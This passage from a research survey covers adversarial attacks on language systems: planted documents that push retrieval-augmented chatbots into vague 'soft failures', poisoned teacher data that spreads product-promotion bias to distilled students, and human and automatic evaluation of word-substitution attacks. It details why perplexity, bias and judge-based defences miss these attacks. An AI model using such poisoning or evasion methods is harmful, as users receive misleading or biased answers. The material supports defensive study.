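One check that needs no reference translation did about as well as COMET. It uses the probability that the translation system gave to its own output. Ordinary perplexity depends only on the wording of the answer, so a predictable sentence such as "The staff were very friendly and helpful" scores well even if it is unrelated to the source. The system's own probability also depends on the source, and it tended to be low when the output was unrelated. Guerreiro and colleagues did not test attacks, and the check might not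 work against one such as SECA, which searches for inputs that make the model more confident in a wrong answer.

### Soft failures in retrieval systems

Many chatbots now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on these systems, describes two steps. First, an encoder turns the question and the documents into vectors, and the system retrieves the documents most similar to the question. A language model then writes an answer from the question and those documents. If the collection includes web pages or other material from outsiders, an attacker can influence the answer by adding a document, without changing the user's question.

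Adversarial text attacks can aim for a false answer, including the induced hallucinations that Sharma and colleagues studied, or for a refusal. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* studies a third aim, which it calls soft failure, where the answer is fluent and on topic but doesn't commit to the fact the user asked for. For example, one test question asked where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place. Before the attack, the system answered Bass Lake. With a planted document in the collection, it still mentioned Bass Lake, but surrounded it with invented alternatives and claims that archives disagreed.

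The attacker in this study can plant one document per question and sees only the system's final answers. An automated search revises the document until the answers are vague enough. The researchers took 100 questions each from Natural Questions (general facts), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and FiQA (finance). They dropped questions the system couldn't answer well without the attack, which left 69 to 87 per set in the main test on Llama-2-7B. They also let the system retrieve one extra document during attacks, so that the planted one wouldn't displace a genuine one.

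A model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each answer's usefulness from 1 to 5. Scores of 4 or more meant a useful answer, 2.0 to 3.5 a soft failure, and below 2 a hard failure, such as "I don't know". The table compares the results on Llama-2-7B with those of Jamming Attack, which its creators designed to cause refusals and the researchers adapted for this test:

| Questions | Soft failures | Hard failures | Jamming Attack, soft | Jamming Attack, hard |
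|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 92.3% | 1.0% | 39.0% | 33.3% |
| FiQA | 98.5% | 0.0% | 75.7% | 14.0% |
| HotpotQA | 79.9% | 13.7% | 26.7% | 38.0% |

A refusal detector would catch many of Jamming Attack's effects but few of the new attack's. The researchers ran existing classifiers for refusals and for unsafe answers, and both flagged almost nothing.

GPT-4.1 mini both guided the search and judged the final answers, which could inflate the success rate. Of four judges that scored answers to Natural Questions, it classified the most as soft failures (90.9%), and the larger GPT-4.1 classified the fewest (80.8%). Four graduate students also rated 50 answers from each set. Their soft-failure rates were within 2.5 percentage points of GPT-4.1 mini's, so the effect doesn't come from the choice of judge.

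The attack's success depends on the victim model. It was much less successful on Qwen3-4B than on the older Llama-2-7B, which dates from 2023. Qwen3-4B's soft-failure rates were 52.9% on Natural Questions and 41.3% on HotpotQA. Documents written to attack Llama-2-7B also caused soft failures in 71.4% of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47.3% from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both models are well behind those of late 2026.

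An operator can't block all cautious answers, because caution is right when the sources really conflict. Models also differ widely in how often they decline to answer without any attack. *The FACTS Leaderboard* tested 15 models on factual questions without a search tool, and the share of questions they didn't attempt ranged from 1.4% to 67.6%.

### Why the perplexity filter failed

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* also tested whether perplexity could separate the planted documents from clean ones. This test checks the model's input before the model writes an answer. The paper measures the separation by area under the curve (AUROC), as Alshaalan and Rodrigues did.

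| Questions | Average perplexity, clean | Average perplexity, planted | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

On Natural Questions, an area of 0.548 is close to guessing. On FiQA, 0.197 means that the planted document had higher perplexity than the clean one in only about 20% of random pairs, so the planted documents were usually more fluent by this measure. A filter that rejects high perplexity would therefore remove genuine financial documents first. Reversing the filter would raise the area to 0.803, but it would reject the most predictable genuine documents, which the study describes as the most reliable.

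On HotpotQA, the averages are almost equal but the area is 0.760. Both can be true because the area depends only on which document in each pair scores higher, while a few extreme documents can shift an average. Most clean documents probably scored below the planted ones, with a few very unpredictable ones raising the clean average. According to the study, a cut-off strict enough to catch the attack would also flag many legitimate documents.

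The researchers then tried defences that examine content. Citation checking tests whether the sources support the answer. Self-RAG uses a model that learned to criticise its own retrieval and answers, and chain-of-verification adds a step that checks the draft answer and revises it. Each cell gives soft failures, then hard failures:

| Defence | Natural Questions | FiQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
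| None | 90.9% / 0.0% | 95.2% / 0.0% | 82.0% / 4.2% |
| Citation checking | 85.5% / 0.0% | 93.4% / 0.0% | 81.6% / 5.4% |
| Self-RAG | 66.7% / 9.4% | 68.1% / 24.2% | 60.2% / 24.5% |
| Chain-of-verification | 61.6% / 1.1% | 77.3% / 0.0% | 57.1% / 8.4% |

Citation checking barely helped because the planted document was one of the sources, and the evasive answer agreed with it. Self-RAG appears to help more, but it replaced many vague answers with refusals, which are at least easier to notice. On FiQA, soft and hard failures together fell only from 95.2% to 92.3%. Chain-of-verification restored more useful answers, but more than half of the answers on every dataset were still soft failures.

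Retrieving more documents didn't weaken the attack either. With Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions, the soft-failure rate rose from 96.7% with four documents to 98.9% with ten.

### Biased answers passed on through distillation

An answer can also be accurate but contain something that serves the attacker. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) studies this in distillation, where a small "student" model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher". The attacker adds biased examples to the teacher's training data. This data poisoning leaves the user's input unaltered, but the planted examples and the student's later answers both have to look normal.

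In the main test, 25 of the teacher's 10,000 training examples promoted an invented company called Gibble in summaries of product reviews. After training, one student correctly summarised a complaint about glass that broke too easily, then recommended shopping at Gibble. The teacher promoted the company in 69.4% of its review summaries and the student in 76.9%, while neither did so on other tasks. Results varied by 7 to 10 percentage points between runs, so the 7.5-point difference alone is weak evidence that distillation strengthens the bias. But the student's rate was also higher in three other pairings of models.

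The clearest increase came when the attacker spread 50 examples across many tasks. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher promoted Gibble 5.6% of the time and the student 33.4%. Scores on MMLU exam questions hardly changed, so an ordinary ability test wouldn't reveal the problem.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested three kinds of filter on the planted training examples:

- **Perplexity.** The planted responses averaged 7.8 and the benign ones 14.1, so a filter would tend to remove the benign ones first. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers measured perplexity with Gemma2-27B, the model that had written the planted responses, and a model tends to find its own writing predictable. The benign responses also came from other tasks.
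- **Bias detectors.** A toxicity classifier flagged none of the planted or clean responses. HONEST, which looks for hurtful language, scored them 0.008 and 0.006. Regard, which measures attitudes towards social groups, rated 32.9% of the planted responses as negative and 61.4% of the clean ones. None of these tools looks for advertising.
- **A model rater.** Qwen2-32B scored examples from 1 to 10 for any kind of bias. The planted examples received low scores, with a distribution that the researchers could not distinguish from those of five clean tasks. The rater had a hard job, because it didn't know what to look for and the researchers had already revised the examples to lower the bias score from a smaller Qwen2 model. The clean tasks also didn't include product reviews.

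Anyone who knew about Gibble could find the planted examples with a text search, and the researchers measured the attack largely this way. Other biases leave no fixed phrase to search for. In another test, student models that summarised recipe reviews suggested a meat dish in 72.4% of their answers, whatever the recipe.

Chaudhari and colleagues propose written rules for each task as a defence. A model rater would apply the rules, and people would review what it flags. For example, the rules could forbid a summary of a product review from recommending other products, or allow generated code to import only approved libraries. The defender wouldn't need to guess the attacker's goal to write such rules. Chaudhari and colleagues didn't test this defence, and it would catch only biases that break a rule someone has thought to write.

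A source check might also catch the advertisements, since the reviews don't mention Gibble. But the grounding test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* exempts statements that don't need support, and a judge might treat a shopping tip as one of those.

### Evidence about the content

To catch a well-written wrong answer, a check has to compare the answer's content with a source the attacker hasn't influenced. For the planted documents, that source could be a separate collection that outsiders can't edit.

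The comparison can also fail. *The FACTS Leaderboard* tested its model judges on 320 responses that people had already rated, 68 of which contained unsupported claims. The published rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 and wrongly rejected 42 of the 252 supported responses, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly rejected 69. A judge that approved everything would have caught none of the 68, but its overall accuracy would have been 79%, higher than either model's.

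Judging whether an answer is correct can be harder than judging whether the sources support it. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the text that a student policy chatbot had retrieved and asked it to score the chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4's average score for support was 1.67, close to the human average of 1.63, but it was more lenient on correctness, averaging 1.44 against the human 1.24. Even on support, GPT-5.4 and the human raters often disagreed about individual answers. Their agreement was 0.40 for support and 0.14 for correctness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

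A trusted reference answer should help, but *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that model judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. The researchers created the conflicts by swapping in false references, so the failure may be less common with true ones. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had earlier proposed that the judge solve a math problem first and then use its own solution as the reference. This needs no outside answer, but the judge may repeat its own mistaken beliefs in the reference.

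Adding more judges provides less evidence than it seems to, because models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this overlap is greater among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a group of $n$ is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}},$$

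where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For ten open-weight judges, the correlation was 0.206, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

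Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independent evidence. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the group's worth from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models alone reached 93.3%, so independence doesn't make up for weaker judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend first testing the judges on a small set of examples with trusted labels to find which mistakes they share.

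## What human judges say about successful attacks

People who design attacks often ask a few readers to check the results. Jin and colleagues had two judges compare TextFooler's texts with the originals and score each pair 1 for similar, 0.5 for ambiguous or 0 for dissimilar. The averages were 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for an inference task, which suggests that most of the texts kept their meaning. Later studies with more judges and other questions had much worse results.

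Attack papers usually relied on small panels of human judges. Dyrmishi and colleagues list three judges for BAE and for BERT-Attack, five for CLARE, six for PWWS and 20 for the genetic attack. Three of the attack papers on their list used no judges. The TextBugger paper used 297, but its questions about naturalness covered single words instead of whole sentences.

### How the question shapes the answer

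*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, by Tonni, Faustini and Dras, gives an example from a film review. The reviewer wrote that the film was "graced with the kind of social texture and realism" that American teen comedies lack. TextFooler changed the quoted phrase to "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", and changed "american teen comedies" to "usa childish comedies".

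Whether the altered review passes depends on the question:

- **What label would you give?** Most readers would probably still call it positive, so the label survives.
- **Are these similar?** The two versions share most of their words and are about the same thing, so a judge could reasonably answer yes.
- **Is the meaning preserved?** "Childish" is an insult and "teen" isn't, and it is unclear what "complied with" means here. A careful judge would answer no.
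- **Was this altered?** Almost anyone would answer yes.

Swapping "good" for "bad" gives the opposite pattern, since nobody will suspect a computer but the correct label has changed.

The results also depend on what judges are told and whether they see the original text. Some researchers tell their judges to ignore typos and grammatical mistakes, which makes clumsy texts more likely to pass. A judge who has seen the original can guess that "complied with" was supposed to mean "graced with", which someone who comes across the altered review on a website can't do.

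### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked several of these questions about the same set of attacks. They ran nine word-substitution attacks on models that classify film and service reviews from the IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp datasets. The attacks produced 25,283 successful altered texts, from which they drew 3,168 for the survey, none longer than 50 words.

Of the 378 participants, 178 came through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and the other 200 through Prolific, a website for paid surveys. In the first part of the questionnaire, each person read five altered texts and five unrelated originals, one at a time, labeled each as positive or negative, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. In the second part, they saw four more altered texts and tried to pick out the changed words, knowing how many there were. In the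 third part, they saw those four texts next to the originals and rated how well each kept the original meaning, from 1 ("No") to 4 ("Yes").

The table includes four attacks that this report has not yet discussed. FGA is a faster version of the genetic attack, IGA and PSO also use evolutionary search, and Kuleshov is a greedy attack like TextFooler.

| Attack | Correct label | Called computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
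|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All altered texts | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Originals | 88.78% | 21.43% | n/a |

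Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that readers would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. Readers also gave the wrong label to 11.22% of the originals, so the attacks account for only the difference, about 17 percentage points. For the top four attacks in the table, the difference from the originals was not statistically significant.

Readers labelled texts from BAE and CLARE least accurately, at 55.4%, when guessing would give about 50%. But they were less suspicious of these texts than of most others, as one might expect, since both attacks take their words from a masked language model.

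These results are hard to reconcile with the attack designers' own checks. Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators recovered the correct sentiment in 84–85% of BAE's texts, slightly more often than in TextFooler's. In the larger survey, TextFooler's rate was 30 points higher than BAE's. BERT-Attack's rate also fell, from 85% on film reviews in Li and colleagues' test to 71.1% in the survey. Different software settings may explain part of these differences, since Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the attacks with TextAttack, whose version of BAE allows larger changes than the original code did.

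### How many words the attack changed

Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts with different shares of changed words, from under 5% to 40%. When more words were changed, readers were more suspicious, found the text less clear and thought it had lost more of its meaning. The number of changed words had no detectable effect on whether readers chose the correct label.

This makes sense if a review's verdict depends more on which words are changed than on how many, so that one badly chosen word can reverse it. It also means that limiting the number of changed words, as many attacks do, may make the text less suspicious without ensuring that its original label still applies.

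Readers found 52.38% of the changed words when they knew how many to look for. If they had picked that many words at random, they would have found about 23%, because the attacks had changed about that share of the words in an average text from this part of the survey.

Readers thought a computer had altered 86.8% of the texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear".

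Dyrmishi and colleagues report odd results on grammar. Readers were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammar errors, and they saw fewer errors in texts with more changed words. BERT-Attack's texts had the fewest errors when readers saw them alone and the most when readers saw them beside the originals, while the reverse was true for CLARE. A mistake in coding the answers could explain all of this. The first part of the questionnaire asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as "errors exist", the true results would be the reverse of the published ones, and readers would be more suspicious of ungrammatical texts, as one would expect.

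### Human filtering in Adversarial GLUE

Wang and colleagues used human judges to decide which altered texts to keep in the Adversarial GLUE benchmark. They recruited 100 workers per task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker first labelled 20 unaltered examples and saw the right answer after each one. Those who got at least 85% right qualified to judge the altered texts. Of the 100 workers on each task, 70 qualified for sentiment but only 33 for MNLI, a harder inference task.

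Five qualified workers then labelled each altered text that had survived the automatic checks, and at least four had to agree on the original label. After all filtering, the success rate was below 11% for every attack on every task, and the filters removed more than 85% of successful texts in most cases. The main exceptions involved an attack based on fixed rewriting rules, which almost never fooled the models even before filtering.

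The paper's abstract says that around 90% of the examples either changed the original meaning or misled the annotators. The paper's own breakdown doesn't support this, because most of the rejected texts never reached an annotator. This is what happened to every 100 successful texts on the sentiment task:

| Outcome | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to fool two other models | 63.6 | 66.9 | 64.9 |
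| Changed more than 15% of the words | 11.1 | 12.0 | 22.4 |
| Fewer than four of five workers agreed | 10.6 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Workers agreed on a different label | 5.4 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Kept | 9.4 | 10.2 | 10.0 |

All three attacks end up with about 10 accepted texts, but their acceptance rates differ widely. Workers saw about 25 of TextFooler's texts and accepted 37% of them. They saw about 13 of TextBugger's, which mostly contain typos, and accepted 78%. The overall filter rate of about 90% is therefore a poor guide to how people judged each attack.

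The rule that four of five workers must agree would also reject some unaltered texts. On unaltered examples, the average qualified worker was right 89.2% of the time for sentiment and 80.4% for MNLI. If workers made mistakes independently, the rule would reject about 9% of unaltered reviews and 25% of unaltered MNLI pairs, because fewer than four workers would label them correctly.

### A "real" success rate

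In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) included human judgments in their success rate calculation. They showed pairs of texts to five judges, all native English speakers or certified at the highest level of English, and asked whether the two texts had similar meaning, ignoring typos and grammar. The judges answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). A pair counted as similar if its average score was at least 2.5.

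The "real" success rate is the raw rate multiplied by the share of successful texts that the judges accepted. It is a valid attack success rate, where "valid" means that the text is similar in meaning to the original. The table shows the results for TextFooler with its usual sentence encoder. The number of accepted pairs is calculated from the two published rates.

| Texts | Raw success rate | Pairs judged similar, out of 100 | "Real" success rate |
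|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 27 | 20.4% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% | 39 | 27.0% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 96.4% | 43 | 41.5% |
| Service reviews (Yelp) | 90.5% | 8 | 7.2% |

Attacks on film and Yelp reviews had nearly the same raw success rate, but the real rate was almost six times as high for film reviews. TextFooler changed a smaller share of the words in Yelp reviews (10.6%, compared with 13.2% in film reviews). But Yelp reviews are much longer, so more words were changed in each one, with more chances to alter something the reviewer had said.

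Herel and colleagues blame the sentence encoder for many of the failures. It gave "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 to "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 to "This movie is so tasty". Their replacement, which averages the vectors from seven classifiers trained on labelled data, scored the same two pairs at 0.63 and 0.95. With it, TextFooler's raw success rate fell on all four datasets but its real rate rose, to 61.4% on film reviews and 36.7% on Yelp. Part of the improvement on reviews may come from the training data, because two of the seven classifiers were trained on Yelp reviews and sentences from film reviews.

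### Why 85.9% and 17.8% can both be right

In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, readers gave the correct label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, while Zhou and colleagues counted only 17.8% of its texts as valid. These figures measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

The survey figure is about the label, whereas Zhou and colleagues require the meaning to survive. A review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly positive or negative. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants also rated meaning, and TextFooler averaged 2.47 out of 4, just under the 2.5 that Herel and colleagues require for a pair to count as similar. TextFooler therefore did well on labels but poorly on meaning in the same survey.

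Human judgments also depend on the texts attacked. In Herel and colleagues' study, the same judges, answering the same question about the same attack, accepted 43 of 100 pairs from Rotten Tomatoes but 8 of 100 from Yelp. Dyrmishi and colleagues used only texts of up to 50 words, which excludes most long reviews.

The 85.9% (165 out of 192) is a share of answers about texts that had already fooled the model. A success rate also includes failed attacks in its denominator, so it is lower. For offensive tweets, Herel and colleagues' judges accepted 27% of the successful texts, or 20.4% of all the tweets attacked.

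An insult that has to get past a moderation filter only needs to keep the label human judges give it, while a specific false claim has to keep its meaning.

### Suspicion on a five-point scale

Dyrmishi and colleagues allowed only two answers when asking whether a computer had altered a text. A 2025 study by Tonni and colleagues used a five-point scale, from 1 (very confident that a human wrote it without alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). They collected 3,715 ratings of short film reviews on Mechanical Turk. A fifth of the reviews were originals, and the rest came from TextFooler, BAE, the genetic attack and an attack that introduces typos.

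Judges rated the original texts 2.05 on average and the altered texts 2.42, both closer to "probably written by a human" than to "uncertain". TextFooler's texts averaged 2.24, and the difference from the originals was not quite statistically significant. BAE's texts were rated the most suspicious, at 2.68. Dyrmishi and colleagues had instead found readers more suspicious of TextFooler's texts than of BAE's, and Tonni and colleagues say they don't know why the results differ.

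To compare their results with the earlier survey, they had to choose a threshold for calling a text suspicious:

| Ratings that count as suspicious | Originals | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 17% | 27% |
| 2 or higher | 61% | 71% |

A paper could therefore use the same ratings to report that people notice about a quarter of altered texts or almost three quarters, depending on the threshold. Tonni and colleagues remark that the looser definition brings their figure closer to the 60.3% in the earlier survey. But it also counts 61% of the originals as suspicious, compared with 21.4% in that survey. The gap between altered and original texts is a better basis for comparison. It is 10 percentage points with either threshold, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues found a gap of 39 points.

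Their sample may explain some of that difference, because it included many texts with a large share of changed words. Raters' expectations probably matter less. When Tonni and colleagues told a new group that most of the texts were altered, the average rating rose from 2.35 to 2.60, but the originals still scored lowest and BAE's texts highest.

*Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Human* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024), a preprint of the same research, compares the suspicion ratings with automatic similarity scores. The correlation was −0.057 for BLEU, −0.094 for BERTScore and −0.138 for BLEURT, a learned score. Even the strongest of these accounts for less than 2% of the variation in suspicion. A stronger correlation would have been hard to detect, because most texts had only one rating and nearly all had similar BERTScores. Still, these results provide no evidence that a similarity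 threshold would remove the texts that readers find suspicious.

### Closeness to the original

In a second study by the same team, *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025), judges saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the changed words in colour. They rated each pair from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). All the altered texts came from TextFooler.

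Judges gave the best rating to only 17.08% of 603 pairs of film reviews and 9.77% of 1,800 pairs of customer reviews from Trustpilot. If a rating of 2 also counts as close, the shares rise to 42% and 38%. The average ratings were 2.94 and 2.82, near the middle of the scale. Many of the same film reviews had seemed fairly human to people who read them on their own, so a text can avoid suspicion without being close to what the reviewer wrote.

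The model attacked on Trustpilot reviews predicted whether the reviewer was a man or a woman. Human judges can't easily check that label, and a review can keep its meaning even if its style no longer fits the writer. Asking judges how close the altered review is to the original is therefore more practical than asking them for the label.

Judges rated pairs of texts as less close when the attack had changed a name. In one review about importing cables "from the us and china", TextFooler replaced "china" with "porcelain". The 100 pairs with a changed name averaged 3.12, and the effect was statistically significant. Two other kinds of odd change, wrong word forms and words from other languages, had no significant effect.

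Tonni and colleagues then added constraints against all three kinds of change and reran the attack on the 449 Trustpilot reviews that judges had rated 4 or 5. Ratings improved for 247 of them, and the average for the whole set improved from 2.82 to 2.54. This probably exaggerates the benefit, because the team re-rated only the worst texts and kept a new version only if it scored better than the old one. Individual ratings vary so much that some scores would have improved even if the judges had rated the same texts again.

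### People and a language model as paraphrasers

The studies above all concern attacks that change individual words or characters, apart from a few sentence-level attacks in Adversarial GLUE. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (October 2026), Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues had people and Llama 3.3, an open-weight language model, rewrite whole statements to try to fool a classifier that labels personal stories as truthful or deceptive. Both the people and the model had up to ten attempts per story and saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each.

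To check whether the rewritten stories kept their meaning, Pfründer and colleagues recruited another 349 people. These judges read a three-sentence summary of the original story, rather than comparing the two versions side by side, and rated from 1 to 5 whether a text "follows realistically from the summary". They rated the original stories the same way, which provided a baseline that most earlier studies lack.

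The stories that people rewrote scored lower than the originals, but those the model rewrote did not. Pfründer and colleagues therefore excluded the 70 lowest-rated human versions, 24% of the total, and none of the model's. They also summarise earlier research on word substitutions, in which changes made by people stayed valid more often than automated ones.

| Aim of the rewrite | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
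|---|---|---|
| Make a deceptive story seem truthful | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truthful story seem deceptive | 52.2% | 4.2% |

The validity check was loose, because a short summary omits most of a story's details. In one example, someone described picking up a niece "around 9am" for breakfast. The model's version left out the time and added a remark about "lasting memories". A summary of the day would probably fit both versions. Such changes matter more here than in a film review, because the correct label depends on whether the events happened. If a rewrite adds an invented detail to a true story, a "deceptive" label may be partly justified.

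The check also compared groups of texts instead of testing each one. The model's versions scored as well as the originals on average, so Pfründer and colleagues kept all of them, including any with low ratings. The 90.6% is therefore not directly comparable to Herel and colleagues' real success rate, for which each sampled text had to pass.

### Agreement, sample size and cost

Judges often disagree about altered texts. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For sentiment, kappa was 0.74 on unaltered texts but only 0.20 on the TextFooler texts shown to workers. It was 0.50 on TextBugger's texts, so TextBugger's typos confused people less than TextFooler's wrong words did. Filtering necessarily raised TextFooler's kappa, to 0.49, because it removed the texts on which workers disagreed.

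Tonni and colleagues had three people rate how suspicious each of 315 texts looked, and measured how far the ratings were from the middle one. A score of 0 means perfect agreement, and 1.33 is the most that three people can disagree. The result was 0.61, which they describe as a little under halfway. Random ratings in the same proportions as the real ones would give about 0.70, which is a more useful comparison. All three judges gave the same rating to 43 texts, compared with about 25 expected by chance. The judges shared some sense of what looks suspicious, but a single rating is weak evidence about any one text.

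Averages over many texts are more reliable, but most figures for individual attacks come from modest samples. With 192 answers, the 85.9% for TextFooler has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish TextFooler from BAE but not from FGA or IGA. Herel and colleagues' result for Yelp comes from 8 accepted pairs out of 100, so the true share could plausibly be between about 4% and 15%.

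None of this research was very expensive. Dyrmishi and colleagues paid their 200 Prolific participants £3 each, or £600 in total. Tonni and colleagues paid 13 US cents per suspiciousness rating, or about $480 for all 3,715. Wang and colleagues paid between 40 cents and $1 for each training batch of 20 examples, and twice that rate for the main work.

Using human judges during the search would cost far more. TextFooler queried its victim model 166 times for an average short film review. At 13 cents a rating, having one person rate that many versions would cost about $22 per review, or roughly $22,000 for 1,000 reviews. Researchers therefore use automatic scores during the search and use human judges only to check a sample of the results or choose the thresholds.

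## How stricter thresholds change the reported success rate

Suppose an attack on ten texts makes the model err on nine of them and fails on the tenth. The nine altered texts have these similarities to their originals: 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.79 and 0.62. The success rate then depends on the threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{ASR}(\tau) = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \cdot \mathbf{1}\{s_i \ge \tau\}.$$

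Here $N$ is the number of texts attacked, $f_i$ is 1 if the model errs on altered text $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $s_i$ is that text's similarity to the original. The last factor is 1 if the text meets the threshold and 0 otherwise.

| Threshold | Successes that pass | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.70 | 8 | 80% |
| 0.80 | 7 | 70% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.98 | 1 | 10% |

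For a fixed set of results, raising the threshold never raises the success rate, but the rate falls unevenly. Raising the threshold from 0.63 to 0.78 removes no successes, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 removes three of the remaining five. Word-substitution attacks leave most of the text unchanged, so their scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale, where small changes in the threshold affect the success rate most.

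### Why the same threshold can give two rates

The table above shows the effect of a post-hoc filter. A search-time constraint with the same threshold can give a higher success rate. Suppose the attack stopped at the wording that scored 0.88 because it was the first to fool the model, but another wording that scores 0.92 would also have fooled it. A post-hoc threshold of 0.90 discards the first wording, so the attack on that text counts as a failure. If the threshold applies during the search, the attack rejects the first wording and continues until it finds the second. If this also happens with the text that scored 0.86, the success rate at 0.90 is 70% instead of 50%.

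An attack that tried every possible wording would succeed at least as often with a constraint applied during the search as with a filter applied afterward at the same threshold. But a greedy search tries only some wordings, and a constraint can occasionally block an intermediate step that would have led to a passing text.

When stricter thresholds apply during the search, an attack can still succeed by finding another word. Morris and colleagues attacked a film review containing the phrase "some clever bits". TextFooler flipped the classifier's verdict by changing "bits" to "smithereens". TFAdjusted, their stricter version of the attack, couldn't use "smithereens", but it flipped the verdict with "traits". A filter applied after the search would have rejected "smithereens" and recorded a failure.

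The search can't make up for a later filter that measures something else. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a version of GCG that rewords a question instead of adding a string to it. They applied one of six cosine thresholds during the search, then used the mutual entailment test as a post-hoc filter. Each cell gives the success rate before and after that filter:

| Cosine threshold during the search | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 1B |
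|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100% / 6.7% | 100% / 15.4% |
| 0.80 | 100% / 14.3% | 100% / 8.3% |
| 0.85 | 100% / 7.1% | 100% / 7.7% |
| 0.90 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 7.7% |
| 0.95 | 93.3% / 6.7% | 92.3% / 0% |
| 0.99 | 80.0% / 20.0% | 83.3% / 16.7% |

Even at a cosine threshold of 0.95, the entailment test rejected nearly every success, so cosine similarity was a poor substitute for it. The final rates are highest at 0.99, but this is weak evidence that a stricter search helps, because the percentages are consistent with samples of only 12 to 15 questions, where 20% would be three successes.

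### Setting thresholds from human ratings

Morris and colleagues first checked whether existing attacks preserved meaning. They took 100 successful texts for each combination of attack and dataset and showed each text, next to its original, to ten workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning." TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that the researchers had proposed as a minimum.

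They then looked for thresholds that would raise the average rating to 4. They asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and compared the answers with the words' cosine similarity. Based on this comparison, they raised the minimum cosine similarity between words from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9. They then generated texts at five sentence similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 texts from each. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved.

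The sentence similarity threshold of 0.98 isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's 0.878. Morris and colleagues measured similarity with a BERT encoder trained on human similarity ratings, while TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder.

TFAdjusted combines these two thresholds with a grammar check and applies all three during the search. The results against BERT were:

| Dataset | TextFooler success | TFAdjusted success | TextFooler meaning rating | TFAdjusted meaning rating |
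|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp (service reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI (inference) | 94.5% | 7.2% | n/a | n/a |
| MNLI (inference) | 95.1% | 14.8% | n/a | n/a |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The altered texts were also harder to spot. When people judged whether short film reviews were real or computer-altered, they were right 69.2% of the time when the altered reviews came from TextFooler and 58.8% when they came from TFAdjusted. Random guessing would give 50%.

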